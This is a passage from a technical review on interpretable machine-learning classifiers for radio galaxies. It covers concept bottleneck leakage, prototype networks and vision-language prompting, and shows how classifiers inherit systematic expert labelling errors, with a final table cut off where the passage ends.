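Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It should have been right half the time but was right 69% of the time.

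The scores were useful because they varied with the shape of the digit. A 9 might get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" than a 0, and the second network can learn which small differences go with odd digits. Leakage occurred even though the first network had never been trained to tell odd from even. Similarly, a hotspot score of 0.3 rather than 0.2 might reflect a galaxy's overall brightness.

One proposed fix is to round each score to yes or no before the second step. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data with uninformative concepts, and accuracy fell back to about 50%, as it should. But rounded scores can still leak information when the list of concepts is long. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about an image. *Leakage and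 Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) therefore goes too far when it says that models with yes-or-no concepts, trained separately from the task, cannot leak by definition.

The bird collection shows how large the problem can be. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concepts annotators had marked in each photograph. The best identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas a standard concept bottleneck model identified 73%. Some of the gap may come from careless annotation, since only one person marked each photograph. But when the researchers limited each concept score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information had come from the wider image. Rounding the scores would not have removed this information,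 since it lowered the standard model's recoverable accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

The concept labels were partly responsible. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same labels, even if the tail is out of view. Any feature that identifies the species then predicts all its concepts. With these labels, the patch-based model's scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but its scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The model often used the head instead. Training on labels made for each photograph raised the body figure from 18% to 46%.

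Filling in concepts from the class definitions would be a serious problem with only two classes. In MiraBest, every FRII would get "yes" for hotspots and every FRI "no", so the hotspot score would duplicate the class score under a more informative name. Astronomers would instead have to judge each concept from each image.

Some recent models have a simpler fault, which is that they can classify accurately even when their concepts are meaningless. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and a common design was still more than 85% accurate on 100 classes of photographs. Both of its steps used only weighted sums, which combine into a single weighted sum, so the concepts made no difference. Adding a ReLU to the first step lowered accuracy with random strings by about 25 points, to near 60%. This was only a partial repair, since accuracy was still far above the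 1% expected by chance.

Leakage isn't always a defect, because a model may need extra information to classify well if the concept list omits something that matters. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but they object to crediting the resulting accuracy to the concepts.

### Prototype networks

Experts also explain decisions by comparison, for example by saying that a lobe looks like the lobe of a known FRII. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that classifies in a similar way. It learns a set of prototypes for each class, ten in the bird experiments. Each prototype is a list of features for a small part of an image.

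For a new image, the network computes a 7 by 7 grid of features and measures the squared distance d² between each cell and each prototype. It turns the distance into a similarity,

similarity = ln((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each prototype keeps only its highest similarity anywhere in the image, and a weighted sum of these values gives the class scores. In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.95 against a prototype from its own species and 1.45 against one from Brewer's sparrow. Those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

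During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest features from a training image of the same class, so a person can look at the part of the image it came from. The method needs only class labels. Across six base networks, adding prototypes changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +2.9 points.

However, the distances are between lists of features, and people may not see the same resemblance. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) asked annotators to compare prototypes with the image parts that matched them, and shows a pair that was close in the network's features but looked very different. The 2025 review *This looks like what?* considers the problem unsolved and describes a related network that gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to bird parts that may look different to people.

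In a user study with everyday photographs, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that people could name the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, but rated only 27% of the individual prototypes as totally useful for identifying it. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) reports that automated scores correlate poorly with how people behave, so they are a poor substitute for user studies.

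Even a convincing match doesn't show which property caused it. A prototype cut from the end of an FRII's lobe could match a new galaxy because both contain a hotspot, or because both have the same background noise.

### A plain-language vocabulary for radio galaxies

A concept bottleneck for radio galaxies would need an agreed list of concepts. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU*, Bowles, Tang and colleagues (2023) derived a candidate list from astronomers' own descriptions. They showed 299 sources from an Australian survey to 19 people, almost all of them astronomers, and asked them to describe the sources in simple English, without terms such as "FRI". This produced 8,486 short phrases. Separately, five experts sorted the same sources using 22 technical classes.

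A program turned each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped phrases with similar meanings and gave each group a one-word tag, which left 213 tags. The team then trained simple models to predict the experts' classes from the tags, and used SHAP to estimate how much each tag contributed. The top 33 tags accounted for 68% of the total contribution. The team merged, renamed or dropped some of these by hand, leaving 22.

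They plan to give volunteers the ten tags that are hardest to compute: amorphous, bent, bridge, core, hourglass, jet, lobe, merger, plume and tail. Software could assign the other twelve, including "edge brightened", the tag closest to the definition of an FRII. "Hotspot" is not one of the 22 tags.

The tags recovered some of the experts' classes better than others. A search for sources whose radio emission traces the host galaxy found 33 of the 45 that the experts had called star-forming galaxies, plus five others. Deeper images showed that at least two of those five were star-forming spirals. Over all the classes, though, the models' average F1 was only 0.35, partly because the sample was small and partly because the experts disagreed. They were unanimous on too few sources to train a model on those alone. The ranking also favours tags that help predict the existing classes, so the vocabulary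 partly reproduces the scheme it is meant to improve on. Bowles and colleagues suggest training image networks to predict the tags, but do not test one.

### Giving a model the definition

Vision-language models accept both text and images, so researchers can give them the experts' definition directly. *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (Drozdova, Kinakh and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 104 confidently labelled test galaxies in MiraBest. The table gives roughly the lowest error each model reached over several versions of the prompt, so the results look somewhat better than a user could expect.

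| Contents of the prompt | Qwen2-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Written definitions of FRI and FRII | 28% | 14% |
| Five similar galaxies with their labels | 16% | 9% |
| Similar galaxies, equally many from each class | 27% | 11% |

Always answering FRII would give an error of about 48%, so either the definitions helped or the models had already learned the classes. Labelled examples helped more. But Qwen lost nearly all of that benefit when the examples were balanced, which suggests it had partly been choosing whichever label was more common in them.

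The answers also depended on the order of the example images, which should not matter. Changing it shifted Qwen's error by up to 10 points, or about ten galaxies. Asking the models to explain their reasoning made them less accurate on average and more variable, though newer models may be steadier.

Fine-tuning on 729 labelled galaxies lowered Qwen's error from 28% with definitions alone to 3.1%. The model may have learned habits of the original astronomers that the written definitions omit, or simply how to interpret radio images.

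### Comparison with attention gates

| Design | What experts supply | What the design guarantees | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention gate with no bypass | A class for each image | The class depends on the weighted features | Which property mattered at a highlighted place |
| Concept bottleneck | A class and concept labels for each image | The listed scores alone determine the class | Whether each score measures what its name describes |
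| Prototype network | A class for each image | The class depends on similarity to parts of real training images | Whether experts see the similarity, and in which property |
| Prompted vision-language model | A definition or a few labelled examples | Nothing about how the model reaches its answer | Whether it used the definition |

Concept bottlenecks require the most work from experts. Labelling MiraBest's 1,222 FRIs and FRIIs for three concepts would take 3,666 judgements from one astronomer, or 29,328 from a panel of eight. But researchers can then measure agreement on each concept separately, and an astronomer can correct a mistake in a single concept.

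None of the four designs guarantees that the network uses a concept as an expert does, so this has to be tested. Saralajew and colleagues tested a model that stores a list of numbers for each concept alongside a score from 0 to 1. When they blurred the part of the bird that each concept described, the concept scores fell by only 0.034 on average, even though the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. An astronomer could run the same test by blanking out a galaxy's hotspots and checking whether the hotspot score falls.

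## Which expert errors a classifier copies

Attention gates, concept bottlenecks and prototype networks all learn from expert labels, some of which are wrong. A classifier can ignore many of these errors, but it may repeat others more consistently than the experts did. Which errors it repeats depends mainly on whether they follow a pattern it can detect in its input.

### Random and systematic errors

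Take a group of FRIs that look alike to a network. Suppose experts label 80% of them correctly and call the other 20% FRII, more or less at random. If the network's output for FRI is p, its average loss over the group is

loss = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 0.8, so training moves the output towards the share of expert labels that are FRI. The network then picks the class with the higher probability, which is FRI for every galaxy in the group, so its predictions don't repeat the experts' errors.

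Now suppose the experts label 90% of small FRIs as FRII, because the images are too blurred to show the fading jets. The loss is lowest when the network's output for FRI is 0.1, so the network labels all of them as FRII, including the 10% that the experts got right. The table combines the two groups.

| Group | Galaxies | Experts' errors | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large FRIs | 800 | 160 | 0 |
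| Small FRIs | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | 200 |

The classifier makes fewer errors than the experts overall, but more on small FRIs. (This assumes that it has plenty of examples of each group and doesn't memorise individual labels.)

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, showed how much random label error a network can tolerate. They trained a small network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits after changing some of the labels to a random wrong digit. They changed the labels only once, before training, so the network never saw the same image with different labels and could not average out the errors that way.

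| Share of training labels that were wrong | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

The last row is less surprising because the right digit was still the most common label. It got 20% of the labels, while the wrong labels were spread over nine digits, with about 9% each. With only two classes, every error goes to the same wrong class, so the wrong label becomes the most common once more than half the labels in a group are wrong. A classifier of FRIs and FRIIs therefore has a much smaller margin for label errors.

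An error can also have a definite cause and still be random relative to the images the network is trained on. If a smudge in an NVSS image misled Miraghaei and Best, the FIRST image may show no trace of it, and a network trained on FIRST images could not then learn when to repeat the mistake. But a source's small size is visible in the FIRST image, so the network can learn any mistake that correlates with small size.

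Disagreement among experts reveals only some of their errors. Guan and colleagues report that two doctors grading the same photograph for diabetic eye disease agreed 55.4% of the time, while one doctor grading the same photograph twice gave the same answer 70.7% of the time. The second figure measures how consistent individual doctors are. The gap between the two suggests lasting differences between doctors, but neither figure would reveal a mistake that all the doctors make.

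Research on language models has reached similar conclusions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on records of chess games could sometimes play better than every player in the data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it chose answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert. An image classifier also normally gives its most probable answer, so it can remove independent errors in the same way.

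Abreu and colleagues point out that people often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can fail. A model can still outperform its sources if people write more about the topics they know well, because better-informed answers are then more common in the data. For a radio galaxy classifier to benefit in the same way, astronomers who are good at classifying small sources would have to supply more of the labels for those sources.

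### How a test score hides copied errors

Suppose experts correctly label 900 of the 1,000 galaxies in a two-class test set. Researchers who don't know the true classes score three classifiers against the experts' labels.

| Classifier | Galaxies it gets right | Score against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 1,000 | 90% |
| Right on 95%, with errors unrelated to the experts' | 950 | 86% |
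| Perfect copy of the experts | 900 | 100% |

The least accurate classifier gets the highest score. The perfect classifier loses a point each time it avoids an expert's mistake. A larger test set labelled by the same experts would only measure the same misleading score more precisely.

A very high score can be evidence that a classifier has copied expert errors. If 20% of the labels are wrong and a network disagrees with only 9% of all the labels, then at least 11% of the labels are errors that the network repeats. The network that Walls and colleagues trained on MiraBest's original labels scored 91% on the uncertain sources. Nobody knows how many of the uncertain labels are wrong, but if more than 9% are, and the network was scored against those same labels, then it has copied some of the errors.

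### Models that outperform their own judges

Psychologists studied this problem before neural networks became common. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinical psychologists judged whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict the psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

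Of the 29 models, 86% predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the other patients, the models predicted better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

A psychologist who is tired or distracted may judge the same scores differently on another day, but a formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg's analysis separates this inconsistency from the errors that the model keeps:

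model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

The best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores had an accuracy (Rₑ) of 0.46. The correlation between a psychologist's weighted sum and the best one (G) averaged 0.68. The product of Rₑ and G is 0.31. Inconsistency would have lowered this to about 0.24, but the psychologists also noticed some useful patterns that a weighted sum can't express, which raised their accuracy to 0.28.

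Bad weighting of the scores therefore reduced accuracy more than inconsistency did. It accounts for the drop from 0.46 to 0.31, and the models copied all of it. The psychologists also seem to have shared much of the bad weighting, because averaging the judgements of all 29 raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72. The averaged judgements correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of them did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model will reproduce any misconceptions the judges share.

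Later studies found similar but smaller gains for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined results from 52 tasks, including medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and bankruptcy prediction. Models did better than the people they imitated on 42 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13). For experts it was only 0.03 (interval −0.07 to 0.10), so these results don't establish that a model of an expert usually beats the expert.

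All of these models were weighted sums, which can't copy any complicated habits a judge has. Goldberg's result may not apply to a deep neural network, which can copy far more complicated habits.

### Astronomers who default to FRII

The relabelling of MiraBest shows how experts can come to share an error. Walls and colleagues invited 14 radio astronomers to classify the dataset's 1,256 images as FRI, FRII or hybrid. Eight took part and supplied 4,641 annotations, an average of 3.7 per image. Only two labelled every image. The team counted the original MiraBest label as one more vote, which raised the average to 4.7 votes per image.

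Several of the astronomers said they chose FRII by default when an image was too blurred to show the galaxy's structure. They had sensible reasons, since a survey detects only the most luminous sources at the greatest distances, and those are usually FRIIs. A small source with two bright spots and no visible tails also looks more like an FRII. FRII may well be the best guess for any single blurred galaxy.

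Expert errors become a problem when everyone makes the same guess. Suppose 70% of a group of blurred sources were really FRIIs and 30% were FRIs, but all the astronomers labeled every source FRII by default. A network trained on those labels would learn to call every such source FRII with high confidence.

The default also makes doubtful sources look certain, because the astronomers agree on them. Walls and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split. Entropy averaged 0.25 for sources that the majority called FRII and 0.40 for those it called FRI. The lower figure may partly reflect the shared default, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the FRIIs were easier to classify.

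The network fine-tuned on the majority votes scored 92% on confident sources and 76% on uncertain ones, compared with 98% and 91% for the network that used the original labels. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team set aside an eighth of the majority-vote network's images for the prediction sets described below, while the other network could train on them. The test set was also an eighth of the data and contained only about 50 uncertain sources, so the 15-point gap on these is about eight galaxies, or roughly twice its standard error.

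The paper doesn't specify which labels the team used to score each network. If they scored each network against the kind of labels it had learned from, the majority votes were harder to predict than the original labels. If they used the original labels for both, some of the gap comes from disagreement between the two groups of experts. Either way, the scores don't show which network classified more galaxies correctly.

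In its internal features, the majority-vote network grouped the FRIs tightly and scattered the FRIIs, while the network trained on the original labels did the opposite. Walls and colleagues attribute this mainly to astronomers choosing FRII by default when unsure. If astronomers used FRI only for unmistakable cases, the FRIs would look alike, and the FRIIs would be a mixture of real FRIIs and anything too blurred to identify. They argue that the smaller training set is a less likely cause, because an earlier network with the same design did well with even fewer images.

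### Prediction sets and soft labels

Walls and colleagues had collected the new labels to test a way of measuring uncertainty called conformal prediction. It gives a set of classes, such as "FRI or FRII", instead of a single class. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right class, and the method uses labelled images that the network hasn't trained on to set the threshold for including a class.

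Suppose a network outputs 0.88 for FRII and 0.12 for FRI, and 99 labelled galaxies are available for setting the threshold. The method asks how unusual it would be for FRI to be the right answer when its output is so low. If the right class had an output of 0.12 or less for 14 of the 99 galaxies, FRI gets a value of

(14 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.15

If a user wants the set to contain the right class 87% of the time, they accept any class with a value above 0.13, which keeps FRI in the set. At 84%, the cut-off rises to 0.16, which excludes FRI.

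The method assumes that the labels it uses to set the threshold are correct. When experts disagree, a variant called Monte Carlo conformal prediction draws each galaxy's label at random from the experts' votes. Walls and colleagues repeated the draw 100 times and kept any class that at least one draw would have included. The variant needs soft labels, which record how the experts' votes split.

The sets were very sensitive to the chosen level. Nearly all contained one class at 84%, but a significant share contained two or three at 85%. Walls and colleagues trace the jump partly to the astronomers' default, which gave many doubtful sources nearly identical, one-sided votes. The default could also have made the sets too small, so that they missed the right class more often than intended, but the team could not check this without knowing the true classes. The size of the sets correlated only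 weakly (0.30) with the astronomers' disagreement.

The team concludes that the method is "severely limited" for radio galaxies because soft labels are hard to obtain. Few people are qualified to supply them, and about five votes per image may be too few to show how uncertain the experts are. Collecting many more would require the work that automation is supposed to save. Even a large panel would not help if everyone followed the same default, since the votes would still be unanimous. The team suggests also asking astronomers to rate their confidence, so that a low-confidence FRII vote counts for less than a high-confidence one.

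### Two studies of blurred galaxies

Ordinary galaxies photographed in visible light are a better place to look for copied errors. Blurring hides the arms of a spiral galaxy and makes it look like a smooth elliptical one. *Systematic Labeling Bias in Galaxy Morphologies* (Cabrera-Vives, Miller and Schneider, 2018) shows a galaxy that more than 95% of volunteers called elliptical, although its spiral arms are clearly visible in a sharper image from the Hubble Space Telescope.

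Few galaxies have Hubble images, so the team devised a measure of bias that doesn't need the right answers. It groups galaxies with similar true size, luminosity and distance. Within a group, the share of spirals should not depend on how sharply the telescope happened to show each galaxy. The measure compares the share f of a class at each level of sharpness with its share f₀ among the sharpest images in the group:

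L = √(average of (f − f₀)²)

The average covers all levels, groups and classes. For example, suppose experts label 70% of the galaxies in one group as spirals when the images are sharp, 60% when they are moderately sharp and 40% when they are blurred. The differences from the sharp-image fraction are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so L is 0.18. Labels without this bias would give a value near 0, apart from chance variation.

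L doesn't measure accuracy. A program that labeled every galaxy a spiral would have an L of 0, because its share of spirals would be 100% at every level of sharpness. A low L is a good sign only if the classifier is also reasonably accurate.

Cabrera-Vives and colleagues compared the bias in several catalogues of galaxy labels. One catalogue came from a support vector machine, a program that finds a boundary between classes in a set of measurements. It used each galaxy's colour, shape and concentration (how tightly its light gathers towards the centre), and learned from 2,275 galaxies classified by experts. In the comparisons with enough galaxies to be informative, its labels were less biased than those of Galaxy Zoo's volunteers. They were also less biased than those of a second group of experts when the team measured sharpness by apparent size, and about equally biased when the team used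 distance instead.

The paper concludes that the program was also less biased than the labels it learned from. The evidence for this is weaker, because only 1,843 of the experts' galaxies were suitable for the comparison. The team says the error bars in that sample were too large to draw significant conclusions about differences between catalogues.

Medina-Rosales, Cabrera-Vives and Miller (2023), in *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning*, got the opposite result with a deep network. They trained ResNet-50 on galaxy images that volunteers had labelled as smooth or as having a disk, using a sample of about 122,000 galaxies. The network agreed with 92% of the labels, but it also learned the bias in them. Its classifications had a bias of 0.378, compared with 0.370 for the volunteers' labels, a difference well within the margin of error.

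The inputs could explain the difference between the two studies. Spirals tend to be bluer than ellipticals, and blurring doesn't change a galaxy's overall colour much. If experts call a blurred blue spiral elliptical, a program that uses colour will group it with other blue galaxies, most of which the experts labelled correctly. The program then gives it the right label, as happened with the large FRIs in the first example. A network that receives the whole image can detect the blur, so it can learn that experts call blurred galaxies smooth.

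Cabrera-Vives and colleagues favour this explanation but did not test it. They acknowledge that a program relying on colour will misclassify unusual galaxies such as red spirals. Medina-Rosales and colleagues came closer to a test, because they also trained a simpler model on catalogue measurements. But they ran that model only with a correction for the volunteers' bias, so one of the four results needed for a proper comparison is missing.

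| Input | Bias without correction | Bias with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images, ResNet-50 | 0.378 | 0.287 |
| Catalogue measurements, simpler model | Not tested | 0.299 |

With the correction, the two inputs gave similar results. Even the missing result would not settle the question about colour, because the catalogue measurements described only the galaxies' light profile, shape and size. The Galaxy Zoo images were in colour, and the network still learned the bias. A reliable clue evidently does not prevent this if the images also contain what misled the people who labelled them. The explanation remains plausible but unproven, because the two studies also differ in other ways, including the type of program and whether experts or volunteers supplied the labels.

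The correction builds the volunteers' likely mistake into the loss. It assumes that they never call a smooth galaxy a disk, but that they call a disk smooth with probability

exp(−α² ÷ 2θ²)

where α is the galaxy's apparent radius divided by the size of the telescope's blur, and θ is a constant estimated from the data. A "smooth" label on a badly blurred galaxy then counts as weak evidence, and the network can call the galaxy a disk without much penalty.

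Medina-Rosales and colleagues found Hubble images of 11 test galaxies that volunteers had called smooth but the corrected network called disks. Eight showed signs of spiral arms, and the other three were unclear. The sample is tiny, but neither study otherwise checks a classifier's disputed answers against better images.

### A bias carried into a catalogue

Copied errors matter more once other scientists use a classifier's output as data. When Buatthaisong and colleagues applied a network fine-tuned on MiraBest to the much larger Radio Galaxy Zoo catalogue, they checked whether the training data had affected the results. MiraBest's galaxies are generally brighter and appear larger than those in the catalogue. Within MiraBest, FRIIs are brighter than FRIs and appear slightly smaller. The network's classifications of the new galaxies followed a similar pattern.

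A network can learn this kind of bias even when every label is correct. If the small galaxies in a training set happen to be mostly FRIIs, it can learn to associate small size with FRII. Wrong labels, such as those from a shared default, would add to the effect.

The team compared its results with the catalogue that Mingo and colleagues made from LOFAR images using their program that applies the 1974 rule. Of 513 galaxies in both catalogues, only 40% had the same class, partly because the LOFAR catalogue puts many galaxies into other categories, such as "small" or "indeterminate". The table shows the 352 that both catalogues call FRI or FRII.

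| Radio Galaxy Zoo class | FRI in LOFAR catalogue | FRII in LOFAR catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| FRI | 154 | 6 |
| FRII | 143 | 49 |

The catalogues agree on 58% of these galaxies, and their kappa is only 0.20. Nearly all the disagreement is in one direction, with 143 galaxies changing from FRII to FRI and only six the other way. Random errors would not produce this imbalance. About 120 of the 143 are small sources.

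The comparison shows a systematic difference between the catalogues, but it can't determine how much of that difference comes from the network, its training data, the telescopes or the other program. LOFAR observes at lower frequencies, where a galaxy's older and fainter emission is easier to detect, so the same galaxy can look larger and have a different shape. Mingo and colleagues' program also tends to classify small sources as brightest in the centre.

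The difference affects the study of low-luminosity FRIIs, which are a challenge for theories of how jets work. In both catalogues, nearly 60% of FRIIs fall below the traditional dividing line. However, of the 158 low-luminosity FRIIs in the Radio Galaxy Zoo sample that also appear in the LOFAR catalogue, only 20 are labelled FRII there, while 83 are labelled FRI. The similar percentages are therefore not independent confirmation, because the catalogues mostly differ on which galaxies are low-luminosity FRIIs.

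The network's confidence was only a weak sign of a copied error. Buatthaisong and colleagues fine-tuned the network ten times from different starting points and recorded how often the ten versions agreed. All ten agreed on about 86% of the galaxies whose class matched in the two catalogues, and on about 77% of those whose class changed from FRII to FRI. The versions were trained on the same labels, so they could easily share a mistake.

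The team tested how the unlabelled images used for pre-training affected the results and found changes in confidence but no clear systematic bias. They did not run the corresponding test for fine-tuning, which would mean training the network on different expert labels and comparing the resulting catalogues. The MiraBest relabelling could supply those labels.

### What matching the experts' regions might add

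Training attention on the regions experts mark could make a classifier more likely to copy their errors. If astronomers call a small FRI an FRII because they miss its faint tails, they will also leave the tails out of the regions they mark. The network then learns from a wrong label while its attention is trained away from the evidence that could have corrected it. But regions could reduce copying if the experts' mistakes are associated with something outside the galaxy, such as an unrelated source nearby, because the network would then have more difficulty learning that association.

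Medina-Rosales and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They averaged their networks' Grad-CAM maps over the galaxies in each class. For galaxies classified as disks, the maps for the network trained directly on volunteers' labels mainly highlighted the bright centre. The maps for the network trained with a correction for biased labels highlighted a wider area that included more of the disk, where faint spiral arms would be. Both networks had the same design and learned from the same images and labels, so the correction seems to have changed which parts of the image affected the classification.

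This suggests that biased labels alone can make a network ignore useful parts of an image. It doesn't show that the network relied on the same regions the volunteers had looked at, because nobody recorded the volunteers' gaze or asked them to mark regions. The maps are also averages, and the team did not test whether they correctly show which regions the network used.

None of the attention experiments described so far directly tests whether training on experts' regions makes a network copy more of the experts' errors. Most of them measured accuracy against human labels, so a copied error would count as a success. A direct test would need images whose correct class is known from another source. Researchers could take sharp images of nearby galaxies, blur them until they resembled distant ones, and ask astronomers to classify the blurred versions and mark the regions they relied on. They would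 then train one network on the astronomers' labels alone, another on the labels and marked regions, and a third on the labels and regions shuffled between galaxies, and compare how often each repeated the astronomers' mistakes on new galaxies. Medical researchers could run a similar test without blurring images, because they can sometimes check a radiologist's reading against a biopsy or the patient's own report of pain.

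## Finding and limiting inherited errors

Testing a classifier against expert labels can't reveal the mistakes it shares with those experts, so finding them usually takes information beyond those labels. Adding more expert opinions mostly corrects the mistakes of individual experts. If the experts all make the same mistake, researchers generally need better measurements or a record of what happened later.

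### Persistent disagreements

Bowles and colleagues looked for suspect labels without collecting new data. They gave their main network 1,000 randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled versions of each test galaxy, and picked out the galaxies it misclassified more than 95% of the time. Errors in only some orientations probably come from the network, but a galaxy misclassified in nearly every version may have the wrong label.

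Eight of the 153 test galaxies met this criterion.

| Galaxy | Experts' label | Possible reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | FRI, confident | A bright spot could be the galaxy's centre or the end of a jet |
| B | FRI, confident | The jets contain broad bright regions, which may be rare among the training FRIs |
| C | FRI, uncertain | The network may have treated one lobe as a whole galaxy |
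| D, E, F | FRI, uncertain | The images show too little structure |
| G | FRI, uncertain | The ratio of distances is hard to judge by eye |
| H | FRII, uncertain | The centre is unusually bright, perhaps because another galaxy lies in front of or behind it |

The attention maps helped with three of them. On galaxy A, the map highlighted the bright spot near the middle of the image. The experts' label, FRI, is correct if that spot is the galaxy's centre, but wrong if it is the end of the only visible jet, because the galaxy would then be brightest at its edge. The radio image alone can't show which it is, but an image at another wavelength that shows the host galaxy might. On galaxy C, an extra highlight at the top left suggested that the network had mistaken one lobe for a complete FRII. On galaxy H, the map also highlighted an unrelated source at the lower right.

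These are guesses about causes, since nobody tested whether the maps were faithful. *Mask of Truth* (2025) warns that a network examining photographs of the eye could focus on the correct region without using the correct feature.

The experts' doubts predicted the disagreements fairly well. The list included six of the 49 test galaxies they were unsure about (12%) and two of the 104 they were confident about (2%). But seven of these eight were FRIs that the network called FRII, which was also its most common mistake overall, so many of the labels on the list may be correct.

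The method can't find an error that the network has learned to repeat, because the network then agrees with the wrong label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 galaxies have wrong labels, and 60 of those errors follow a pattern the network has learned. If the network disagrees with the other 40 wrong labels and with 50 correct ones, astronomers who review all 90 disagreements will fix 40 labels and leave 60 wrong.

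### More expert opinions

The simplest way to combine several experts' labels is a majority vote, but a vote can overrule the one person who noticed something. In adjudication, experts label each image separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on until they settle on a label. An astronomer who spotted a faint tail can then point it out to colleagues who missed it.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) studied this for diabetic eye disease in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*. When three retina specialists discussed their disagreements, the grade they agreed on sometimes differed from their original majority vote. The most common reason, in 36% of these cases, was that the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The team then used a small set of these agreed grades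 to tune a network and gave it sharper images. Its AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease rose from 0.934 to 0.986. Because the team made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the discussions contributed.

Discussion takes a lot of expert time, and it can't recover evidence that nobody noticed. With soft labels, experts don't have to settle on one answer. A network trained on a six-to-two vote for FRII learns to output about 0.75 for that class, whereas a majority label would push its output towards 1.

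Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about 50 judgements for each of 10,000 small everyday photographs. Networks trained on the resulting vote shares did better on new kinds of images than networks trained on single labels, and were harder to fool with deliberately altered images. Radio astronomy can supply far fewer votes per image, as the 2026 relabelling of MiraBest showed.

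Another option is to model each annotator's habits. Suppose astronomer A labels 95% of both classes correctly. Astronomer B also recognises 95% of FRIIs but calls 40% of FRIs FRII. If A says FRI and B says FRII, and the classes are equally common, the odds are

FRI : FRII = (0.95 × 0.40) : (0.05 × 0.95) = 8 : 1

A simple vote would be tied, but the model gives B's answer less weight because B often says FRII when the galaxy is an FRI. When the true classes are unknown, a program has to estimate these error rates from how the annotators agree and disagree. If every astronomer shared B's habit, they would agree with one another, and the program could wrongly rate them all as accurate.

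*MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues) applies the idea to outlines of the evidence instead of class labels. It learns a list of numbers describing each annotator's style, such as a tendency to draw outlines too large, and uses them to generate the outlines that each annotator would have drawn on images they never marked. It also learns how much weight to give each annotator when training a classifier's Grad-CAM maps. Because the data didn't record who drew which outline, it matches each real outline to the most similar generated one.

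The team tested this on CT scans after artificially growing or shrinking the radiologists' outlines.

| Training regions | Accuracy, pancreas tumours | Accuracy, lung nodules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| One annotator's outline, chosen at random | 86.4% | 66.8% |
| Consensus of the annotators | 88.8% | 67.4% |
| MAGI | 90.0% | 69.0% |

The gain over a simple consensus was 1.3 percentage points for the pancreas, which is three or four scans in a test set of about 280. For lung nodules it was 1.6 points on 2,400 images, but the networks learned from only 100 images and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varied between training runs. The healthy scans and tumour scans in the pancreas test also came from different collections, so a network could have scored well partly by telling the collections apart.

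Guan and colleagues used annotator models for class labels. They gave their network for diabetic eye disease a separate output for each doctor and learned weights for combining the outputs. This worked better than training on the doctors' average opinion.

### Better measurements

Sharper images can reveal a shared error directly. When researchers have such images for only a few objects, they may still be able to correct the remaining labels statistically if they know which observing conditions cause the mistake. Medina-Rosales and colleagues did this for volunteers who called blurred disk galaxies smooth. Their corrected loss compares the volunteer's label with the label that a volunteer would probably have given:

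P(volunteer says smooth) = p(smooth) + p(disk) × m

Here p is the network's output, and m is the chance that a volunteer mistakes a disk for a smooth galaxy at that level of sharpness. The table uses the paper's fitted formula for m. In each row, a volunteer labelled the galaxy smooth, but the network gives disk a probability of 0.9.

| Galaxy's radius ÷ telescope's blur | m | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
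|---|---|---|---|
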